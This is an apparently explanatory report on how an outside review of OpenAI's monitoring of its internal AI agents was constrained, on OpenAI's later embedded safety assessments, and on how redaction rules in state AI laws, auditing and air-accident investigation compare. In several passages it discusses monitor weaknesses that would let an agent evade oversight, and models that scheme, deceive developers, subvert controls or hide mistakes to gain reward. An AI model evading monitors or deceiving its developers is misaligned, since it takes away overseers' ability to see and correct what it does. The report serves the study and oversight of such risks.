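An evaluator's bargaining power also depends on how many companies are willing to let it in. If METR can work at four companies, it can risk annoying one of them. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion this autumn included a rule barring evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time. That would help protect trade secrets, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on its current host.

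#### Did OpenAI get the credit?

In August, OpenAI's technical report on the hack announced that METR and Redwood Research would publish an "independent report", and METR used the same word in the title of its report. A reader who saw only that word would not have known that OpenAI had set the review's scope.

OpenAI got less credit from the review in October. It told Reuters that the findings had helped strengthen its safeguards, but it didn't claim the review proved its monitoring was sound, and the headlines were about flaws. Some readers may still have taken the review as stronger evidence than OpenAI claimed, since Radar Digital called the evaluators "auditors".

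If all three premises hold, people shouldn't treat a review on these terms as an independent assurance that a company is safe, though its findings aren't necessarily wrong. The pressures the critics describe would mostly lead evaluators to say too little, so the flaws METR did report are, if anything, more believable. The critics' argument should make readers more doubtful about the good news, such as the monitor's low error rate, and about what the public summary omits.

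### The case for accepting the terms

#### OpenAI might have refused access otherwise

No law required OpenAI to let Rein and Kaufman read its code. Platformer, a technology newsletter, likewise described the outsiders' access in the August investigation as a voluntary step in a country that regulates AI companies lightly. If METR had insisted on full editorial control, OpenAI could have refused, and then nobody outside the company would know about the gaps in its monitoring.

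OpenAI also had a specific reason to worry, because Rein had tested Anthropic's monitoring only four months earlier. Reuters reports that AI companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Someone who has studied two companies' monitors can hardly avoid comparing them, and might pass on a good idea without noticing.

This explains why OpenAI wanted to check the text. It doesn't explain as well why METR had no right of its own to describe what was missing, since OpenAI in August and Anthropic in November granted some form of that right along with deep access. OpenAI might not have granted it in July, before the hack became public and the industry's leaders had endorsed editorial independence. Only METR and OpenAI know whether METR asked for it.

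#### The findings led to fixes

If OpenAI's unchecked statement about its patches is true, the October review made its agents safer to run, even though the public learned little. OpenAI's staff deserve some of the credit, since they had already spotted one of the larger gaps. But the evaluators also found several flaws that were new to the company, which made the review worthwhile.

The flaws Rein and Kaufman found make the review valuable, but they don't show that it was independent. A consultant hired by OpenAI and sworn to total secrecy could have found the same flaws. To find them, reviewers only needed to be independent of the people who built the monitor, so that they didn't share the builders' assumptions. Rein and Kaufman fully met that condition. But a member of the public deciding whether to believe the results needs the reviewers to be independent of OpenAI as a whole, and Rein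 and Kaufman didn't have that independence when publishing them.

Secrecy also works best for flaws that the company wants to fix. The company will probably fix a flaw that costs little to repair even if nobody outside hears of it, but it may put off an expensive repair for years unless customers, journalists or regulators start asking about it.

#### METR disclosed the limits

METR disclosed the main terms of the October review and the claims it hadn't checked, so a careful reader can give the public summary roughly the weight it deserves. This counts in METR's favour, because an evaluator trying to pass off a controlled review as an unrestricted one would have kept quiet about both.

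However, most people read about the review in news stories rather than on METR's website, and those stories tend to omit or garble the limits. Disclosure also can't replace the missing information. Readers who know that METR couldn't describe the redactions have reason to be cautious, but they can't tell whether the redactions hid anything of concern.

#### It was a pilot and not an audit

This is probably the best of the four replies. Outsiders need to be able to rely on an audit, so the company under review shouldn't control the auditor's report. The October review was instead meant to find weaknesses and try out a new kind of access. OpenAI's researchers and security staff most needed its results, and they got all 61 pages. Informing the public wasn't the review's purpose, so it makes little sense to fault it for not doing that.

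The facts mostly support this reply, since before METR knew what it would find, it had agreed to publish little. The reply would fail only if METR or OpenAI later publicly cited the review as evidence that the monitoring works. They negotiated the terms of a pilot, so neither can fairly claim the authority of an audit.

Pilots also set precedents, because the next company METR approaches may ask for the same terms OpenAI got. If METR refuses, it will have to explain why it no longer accepts them.

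A pilot is also supposed to teach people something, and under these terms OpenAI learned far more than anyone else. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control of AI is still too young for outsiders to rely on what she calls "opaque judgment". She says evaluators have no settled methods to apply, so researchers need to see one another's evidence to develop them. Cotra works for METR and was one of the investigators in August, but she was writing in her own name and about evaluations in general. Her argument applies well to the October review. A team repeating the review at Google would have to work out most of the method again from the public summary. Hiring Rein or Kaufman could help, but they might not be allowed to tell the team very much.

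## Did the terms change in OpenAI's November 2026 assessments?

METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on 28 July 2026, a week into the October review, while Rein and Kaufman were still working inside OpenAI. (A propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.) The post makes proposals about the questions a thorough investigation should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share their findings.

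These proposals were for investigations after something goes wrong, such as the Hugging Face hack, whereas the October review was a planned test. They also came after METR had accepted the review's terms, too late to affect them.

By November, OpenAI had agreed to let two other evaluators, Apollo Research and Transluce, tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. It is unclear whether METR has the same right.

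### The September pledges

In September, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same level of access as its employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September with a similar pledge of "employee-like access".

That phrase clarifies little about publication, because employees can read a lot of a company's internal material but usually can't publish any of it. Korbak had real employee access at OpenAI, and by his account he lost his job over how he communicated with METR. Anthropic has been clearer about publication, since it wants evaluators to give the public evidence as well as conclusions.

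Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI addressed publication in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Companies would get time to fix problems before an assessor published them, and could request redactions, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also asks assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It expected several assessors to divide this work according to their expertise.

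Outside groups also proposed terms. GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* on 21 September. The paper recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. It proposes covering three areas first, including the monitoring of internal agents. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that the evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

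### The four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme, meaning covertly work against their developers. It is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on the other three claims.

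Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it for more than $5 billion.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR also plan a second assessment of the monitoring system.

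Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* on 13 November, three days before OpenAI's announcement, and explained the conditions in more detail than most evaluators do. The pilot will run for six weeks from early December. Transluce isn't taking payment, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers all its outside assessors compensation and that some decline it.

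### Scope and requests for more access

OpenAI says it gives assessors the access each evaluation needs, which may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. But each assessor works within a defined area. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but its work is limited to one training run and to the access and resources it has agreed on with OpenAI.

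Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

This list of requests could be as useful as a statement about redactions. Suppose Transluce wants to check whether a test misses a certain kind of deception, and OpenAI refuses to show it the relevant transcripts. Transluce would have no findings on this point for OpenAI to redact, so readers of the final report would learn about the gap only from the list.

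The October review had a similar gap because Rein and Kaufman couldn't check whether any agent had exploited the weaknesses. It isn't known whether they asked for the access they needed to do so.

### What employees tell the assessors

Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

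For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found, subject to redaction. Without access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could write that the company had declined to attest to a statement about monitoring, and that Apollo was therefore less sure the monitor would catch subversion.

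The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees misremember things and sometimes pass on rumours. It also lets OpenAI keep a true and embarrassing fact out of the report by declining to confirm it. Readers would know that something was missing, but they couldn't tell from the refusal whether the statement was true.

No such rule is known from the October review, so on this point Apollo's terms may be tighter than METR's were.

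Apollo also needs OpenAI's approval to speak to particular employees. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would probably deter an employee who wanted to raise a concern quietly. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

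### Disputes, conflicts of interest and timing

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

Nothing like this was reported for the October review. The committee is separate from the managers whose work Transluce is examining, but it is still part of OpenAI. Transluce hasn't mentioned an outside arbiter.

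The committee will also receive Transluce's findings without redactions, so people with authority over the company can see what the public can't and ask managers why they haven't fixed a problem. The October terms are not known to have included such access.

Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also has protocols on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, which normally require people to wait before moving between jobs with conflicting interests. Such a rule could help with conflicts like the job talks between Anthropic and one of METR's evaluators. Depending on how OpenAI wrote it, the rule could also keep an assessor from taking secrets to a rival.

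Another protocol covers "responsible disclosure periods", the time a company gets to fix a flaw before an evaluator publishes it. The public summary came out ten weeks after Rein and Kaufman finished their work. A delay like this can make a redaction unnecessary, but readers then learn about an older version of the system.

### The redaction rule

According to Apollo's account of the redaction rule, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". The rule also allows Apollo to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

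| | October review | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI may remove or ask to remove | Anything it judges confidential or sensitive | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Limit on OpenAI's reasons | None reported | An unfavourable finding is not enough | None announced |
| Describing the effect of redactions | Only with OpenAI's consent | Yes | Yes, if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
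| Describing limits on access | METR disclosed the main limits | Apollo may explain its conditions and limitations | Transluce will list its requests and OpenAI's answers |

Suppose Apollo finds that 3% of a model's training tasks rewarded it for hiding mistakes. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have removed the whole sentence as sensitive, and the evaluators would have needed its consent to mention the gap. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI could still ask to remove the figure and the names of the tasks. Apollo could then publish something like this:

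> Some training tasks rewarded the model for hiding mistakes. Our conclusion depends on our estimate of how many did, but OpenAI removed that estimate, so readers cannot judge whether the problem was rare.

This is a large improvement. Readers would know that the problem exists, that a number is missing and that the number matters.

The limit on OpenAI's reasons for removing findings is weaker than it looks, mainly because of the word "simply". A finding can be both unfavourable and confidential, and almost everything an assessor learns inside a company is confidential at first. OpenAI's sample contracts from 2025 counted even the tester's own work as confidential. If the new agreements define "confidential" as broadly, OpenAI could nearly always give a permitted reason for removing a bad finding, and Apollo would find it hard to prove that the real reason was embarrassment.

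Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is probably the better protection, because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. If OpenAI gave a false reason for removing the 3% figure, Apollo could still tell readers that its conclusion relied on a redacted figure. OpenAI might object that the explanation itself revealed something confidential, and it is unclear who would decide.

It is also unclear whether Apollo could refuse a redaction. Both Apollo and Transluce write that OpenAI may "request" redactions, which suggests they could refuse. But OpenAI told NPR that assessors will be able to publish after it has redacted confidential information, which suggests that OpenAI decides. Even so, the terms look better than those in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, which put no limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing publication.

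Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will have access to at least one such model.

The second restriction could hide a lot, because a company's internal models are often its most capable and its staff may give them access that no customer's agent has. If OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but missed deception in an internal one, Transluce could tell the Safety and Security Committee but not the public. Transluce has already told readers that the restriction exists, but it is less certain whether it could also say that the results for the internal model were worse.

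### Does METR have the same rights?

METR may have the same rights as Apollo, but no one has publicly confirmed this. Apollo and Transluce had posted accounts of their new terms, but a week after OpenAI's announcement METR had not posted one on its *Updates* page, where the newest item was still its 5 November review of Anthropic's risk report.

There are some reasons to expect better terms than in October. OpenAI describes a single set of protocols for the whole programme, including one on publication. METR had also just secured the right to describe redactions at Anthropic, and would probably have asked OpenAI for at least as much.

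However, the agreements are evidently not identical, since Transluce's redaction terms differ from Apollo's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's consent to "meta-transparency" an essential part of the pilot. Apollo uses this term for explaining the conditions and limits of its own work. Apollo may therefore have negotiated for rights that the other assessors don't have. METR itself worked at OpenAI under two sets of terms in the same weeks of the summer.

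The second monitoring assessment matters most here because it would cover the same subject as the October review. OpenAI says only that it has "preliminarily agreed" to it, so the disclosure terms may not be settled yet. OpenAI's description of the plan links to METR's proposal for such assessments, published on 14 October. METR published the approach to transparency behind its right at Anthropic on the same day, so it would probably want a similar right in a new review of OpenAI's monitor.

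Even if METR gets that right, it probably won't be able to describe what OpenAI removed from the October review. A new agreement would normally cover new work, so what Rein and Kaufman learned in July and August would stay under the old one unless OpenAI agreed otherwise. The second assessment could still show whether the monitor now works, which most readers would care about more.

A restriction like the one on Transluce's results could be a serious problem for METR, because OpenAI's internal agents may run on unreleased models. METR might then have to leave some of the agents' traffic out of any public estimate of the monitor's coverage. Nothing indicates that OpenAI has asked METR for such a restriction.

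### Criticism and replies

Most critics have objected to how little the assessors can see, and have said less about what they can publish. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

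Korbak wrote that embedded auditing will work only if the auditors have employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has his own dispute with OpenAI, but he knows from the Hugging Face investigation what outside investigators ask for. Mowshowitz says former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

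Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists, given that nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and thinks the four partners are good choices. But he writes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He takes this as a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge.

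Some of the assessors said their access was limited. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo had said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

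OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied to the general criticism by saying that the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. The industry does lack an agreed standard, but OpenAI could have chosen from several proposals that GovAI, Apollo and the AI Evaluator Forum had published in September. Ahmad's document had also made it fairly clear that each assessor would get only part of the work, which is hard to reconcile with what Altman had promised ten days earlier.

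The critics seem right that this is not employee-like access. But the disclosure terms are better than October's, and they make the access problem easier to see. Meinke could complain publicly while Apollo's pilot was still under way. If Apollo's reports are inconclusive, Apollo will be able to tell readers how much the restrictions contributed to that.

### No reports yet

No assessor appears to have published a report under the new terms by 4 December 2026, when EconoTimes described Apollo's reports as still planned. Transluce was due to start work that month and should finish in mid-January. If its report then takes as long to appear as the October review's public summary did, it will come out in late March. Apollo's four months of work would end in mid-March if it started at the announcement, though its report on training could come earlier.

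Until one of these reports is published, outsiders can't know how often OpenAI will ask for redactions or how much detail it will let an assessor give about them.

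## What do laws and other professions require when a reviewer's findings are withheld?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that lets an AI company redact its published safety documents but requires it to describe what it removed and why. These laws didn't govern the October review, because they cover documents that a company has to publish by law, and METR released the public summary voluntarily. The rules for financial auditors and air-accident investigators are stricter and let the reviewer decide what the final report says.

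### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the largest AI models to publish a transparency report with each new one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Companies may redact these documents where "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.

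OpenAI had much more freedom to redact in the October review than SB 53 allows, because it could remove anything it judged confidential or sensitive. Under SB 53, confidentiality alone doesn't justify a redaction, and embarrassment isn't a permitted ground.

The company must also "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published document. For example, it might write that it removed the number of agents it runs because the number is a trade secret. The description only has to be as detailed as the reason for the redaction allows, so the company can write a vaguer one if a precise description would help an attacker. It must keep the removed information for five years.

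SB 53 doesn't require a company to say whether a redaction matters. If a company writes that it removed a chart to protect a trade secret, readers know what kind of thing is missing and why, but not whether the chart was a minor illustration or the main evidence that the company's safeguards work. In its redaction summary statements, METR tells readers whether anything important is missing but not necessarily what it was, so readers would ideally get both kinds of disclosure.

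The company also writes the description. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to publish a compliant document, and publishing one with an unexplained redaction presumably counts as a failure. But nothing in SB 53 lets an official demand the unredacted text just to check it. The attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit, though someone would first have to suspect that a redaction was improper.

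New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), has almost the same wording. It is part of the state's RAISE Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

The first version of the RAISE Act would have required a developer to show the attorney general its unredacted safety protocol on request, and to keep a full copy for as long as the model was in use plus five years, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that text, and its redaction rule doesn't mention such access. This was a loss because an official who can compare the redacted and unredacted protocols doesn't have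 to rely on the company's description of the redactions.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the main safety requirements of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). These include a requirement that the developer follow its own framework, which must explain how it manages the risk that a model gets around oversight. An auditor could therefore examine a monitor much like the one at OpenAI.

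The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. But the company may require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These rules would allow OpenAI's use of an escort and company laptops.

The public would get much more than it did from the October review. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. For the October review, this would have meant publishing something like the 38-page version that went to the leaders of METR and Redwood Research, though OpenAI might have redacted more from a public version. The report must also name the people who worked on the audit and explain their methods, the kind of information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

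The grounds for redaction and the duty to describe redactions are the same as in California. The company must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. No such duty is known for the internal report on the October review.

SB 315 is less clear about what officials can see. The company sends a redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and if they ask for access to the report, they get it "with redactions". However, another clause exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from public-records requests. The legislators seem to have expected officials to hold an unredacted report sometimes, but the audit clause doesn't entitle them to one.

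The Illinois act also leaves the summary to the company, which could write a favorable summary of a mixed report. Readers could check the summary against the redacted report, though, and the act forbids materially misleading statements about the company's compliance with its framework. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the auditor would have sent the attorney general a summary that "fairly presents, in all material respects, the outcome of the audit". California dropped audits from the final law.

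### The European code of practice

The European Union relies more on its regulator. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for companies that have to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The code is optional, since a company can show that it complies with the act in other ways, but OpenAI has signed it.

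A company that follows the code gives the Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. If publication is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, the company also publishes summaries. It may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't appear to require a description of each omission, so it seems weaker than the American laws on this point. But the AI Office can ask for the detailed documentation, which the company should keep for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

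According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, including by requesting information. Rein and Kaufman were still at OpenAI on that day.

| | Permitted grounds for redaction | Must the company describe it? | How long must it keep the full text? | Who can see the full text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October review | Whatever OpenAI judged confidential or sensitive | No known duty | No known duty | The two evaluators and some OpenAI staff |
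| California (SB 53) | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes | 5 years | No official has a stated right |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | Same as California | Yes | 5 years | The redaction rule names no official |
| Illinois (SB 315, audits from 2028) | Same as California | Yes | For audit reports, while a model is deployed plus 5 years | The auditor; officials are promised only a redacted report |
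| EU code | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information | Apparently not | At least 10 years | The AI Office |

### Did any of these laws apply to the October review?

Only SB 53 and the European rules were in force during the October review. SB 53's redaction clause covers documents that a developer publishes "to comply with this section", meaning its framework and transparency reports. The public summary was neither, and METR isn't a developer. SB 53 therefore requires OpenAI to explain cuts to its own framework, but didn't require it to explain cutting an outsider's criticism.

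SB 53 would partly cover the October review if OpenAI used it in a document the law requires. One such document is the transparency report on a new model, which must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If OpenAI cited the October review there and then redacted part of that passage, it would have to describe the redaction. The law would not cover the rest of the internal report.

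SB 53 might also have given the state information that the public lacks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of AI. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The October review tested a monitor meant to guard against that kind of risk, so OpenAI may have mentioned the review in a summary. But OpenAI could argue that a test of a monitor isn't an assessment of catastrophic risk.

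SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a weakness in a monitor as a safety incident. The law does count it as an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk. But it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and Rein and Kaufman couldn't check whether any agent had used the weaknesses outside tests.

The evaluators couldn't have relied on SB 53's whistleblower protections either. The law bars companies from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting a serious danger to the authorities, but it protects only employees. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed has the same limit, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. If a redaction had hidden a serious danger, an OpenAI employee working on such risks would have had more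 legal protection for reporting it than Rein or Kaufman.

The European code asks companies to give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. It is doubtful whether this request covers a test of an internal monitor. The AI Office might still be able to ask OpenAI about the review, but that would not add anything to the public summary.

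### Financial auditors

An auditor who can't get enough evidence about a company's accounts must tell readers. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, which many countries use, the auditor's response depends on how much the missing evidence could matter. If a retailer won't let the auditor count the stock in one of its twenty warehouses, the auditor would probably give a qualified opinion, meaning that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of the missing evidence. If the retailer withheld its bank records, the auditor might have to resign or issue a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. In a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor must explain what they couldn't check.

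METR did fairly well by this standard, since it disclosed the main gaps in its data and access.

OpenAI's right to redact is much harder to reconcile with auditing. A company can argue with its auditor over a draft, but it can't remove a sentence from the signed opinion. The short public summary is more consistent with auditing practice, since audit opinions are usually only a few pages long and the auditor's working papers stay private.

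A monitor also has more in common with a company's internal controls than with its accounts. One such control might be a rule that two people must approve every large payment. Auditors of the larger listed companies in the United States have to test these controls. If they find even one "material weakness", they must identify it and conclude that the controls are not effective. They judge the controls as of a particular date, so a company can fix a weakness beforehand, but the auditor has to test the fix. METR described OpenAI's weaknesses in general terms, but it gave no overall verdict and hasn't tested the patches.

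The comparison fails partly because a listed company needs its audit. The US securities regulator generally won't accept accounts on which the auditor has disclaimed an opinion, so hiding the bank records would get the retailer into serious trouble. OpenAI didn't need METR's approval for anything, so it could have carried on as before if METR had refused to give an opinion.

Auditors also have settled standards for what a set of accounts should contain, and long experience of deciding which errors matter. There is no agreed standard for what share of its agents' work an AI company should monitor, so METR could estimate OpenAI's share but couldn't say whether it was high enough.

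Publishing findings also creates less of a security risk for auditors than for AI evaluators. A dishonest employee might exploit a published weakness in payment controls, but an audit opinion wouldn't normally contain enough detail to show how. An AI evaluator often needs to give that much detail to convince other experts that a flaw is real.

### Air-accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and decides what to publish about them. It often needs help from the company that built or flew the aircraft, so it can make that company a "party" to the investigation. The company's engineers then work under the NTSB's direction. The company can't send lawyers or insurers to represent it, and it can't release information from the investigation without the NTSB's permission. The company may propose findings, but the NTSB decides which to adopt.

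In the October review, OpenAI controlled confidentiality and the investigators needed its permission. Under the NTSB's approach, OpenAI's engineers would still have explained the monitor to Rein and Kaufman and pointed out mistakes in the draft, but they could not have removed a correct finding.

The NTSB also withholds some information, but the company whose aircraft crashed doesn't decide what is withheld. Federal law generally protects trade secrets that companies give the NTSB, but the agency may publish them to protect health and safety after hearing the company's objections. The law also forbids the NTSB to release cockpit voice recordings, although it can publish the relevant parts of a transcript.

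Companies might be more willing to accept this arrangement because another rule bars the use of the Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The public summary had no such protection, which gave OpenAI's lawyers another reason to want control over its wording. A future law on AI reviews could offer companies this protection in exchange for giving up the right to redact.

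The NTSB offers little guidance on some of the problems METR faced, though. It can legally demand evidence, whereas METR saw what OpenAI chose to show it. The NTSB also normally starts work after an accident, but the October review was a planned test. NTSB investigators can also draw on decades of earlier cases and detailed rules for building and flying aircraft.

The NTSB's rules are hardest to apply to a security flaw that hasn't been fixed. If the NTSB announces that a certain bolt tends to crack, airlines can inspect their bolts, and the announcement doesn't make any more of them crack. But an agent could use instructions for hiding from OpenAI's monitor if METR published them before OpenAI had fixed the flaw. Even aviation has a different procedure for deliberate harm, and the FBI can take over an investigation from the NTSB if a crash may have been a crime.

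### The October note under each set of rules

METR told readers about the redaction terms and the removed exploit in the public summary. The notes below are all invented examples, based on METR's published findings, of what readers might have seen under other rules.

Under the redaction rule in California and New York, OpenAI would write the note:

> We removed the working steps of one exploit to protect our cybersecurity.

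If OpenAI had made four other redactions, it would have had to describe those too.

In Illinois, the evaluators would also have to explain what they had reviewed. The last sentence would come from OpenAI:

> We read the monitor's code, prompts and settings and interviewed about a dozen employees. Our access did not let us check whether any agent had used the weaknesses we found. [OpenAI removed the working steps of one exploit to protect its cybersecurity.]

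Under the EU code, OpenAI could publish a summary with no note at all. If it chose to add one, it might be as general as this:

> This summary leaves out details that could weaken our safeguards, as well as some sensitive commercial information.

A financial auditor would have to give a verdict, which METR did not. If the auditor considered the weaknesses serious enough, the note might read:

> In our opinion, the monitor was not effective on 21 July, because an agent could have avoided it in several ways. We could not check whether any agent did so, and we give no opinion on that question.

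An investigator with the NTSB's independence would make the redaction itself:

> One exploit could have kept hundreds of an agent's recent actions from being monitored. We have left out the steps because they could help an attacker. OpenAI commented on our findings but did not approve this report.

The choice of rules would have made little difference for the exploit, since METR was able to tell readers about that redaction anyway. It would have mattered more for any redaction OpenAI didn't want to mention. The state laws would have required OpenAI to describe such a redaction, and the NTSB's rules wouldn't have allowed OpenAI to make it.
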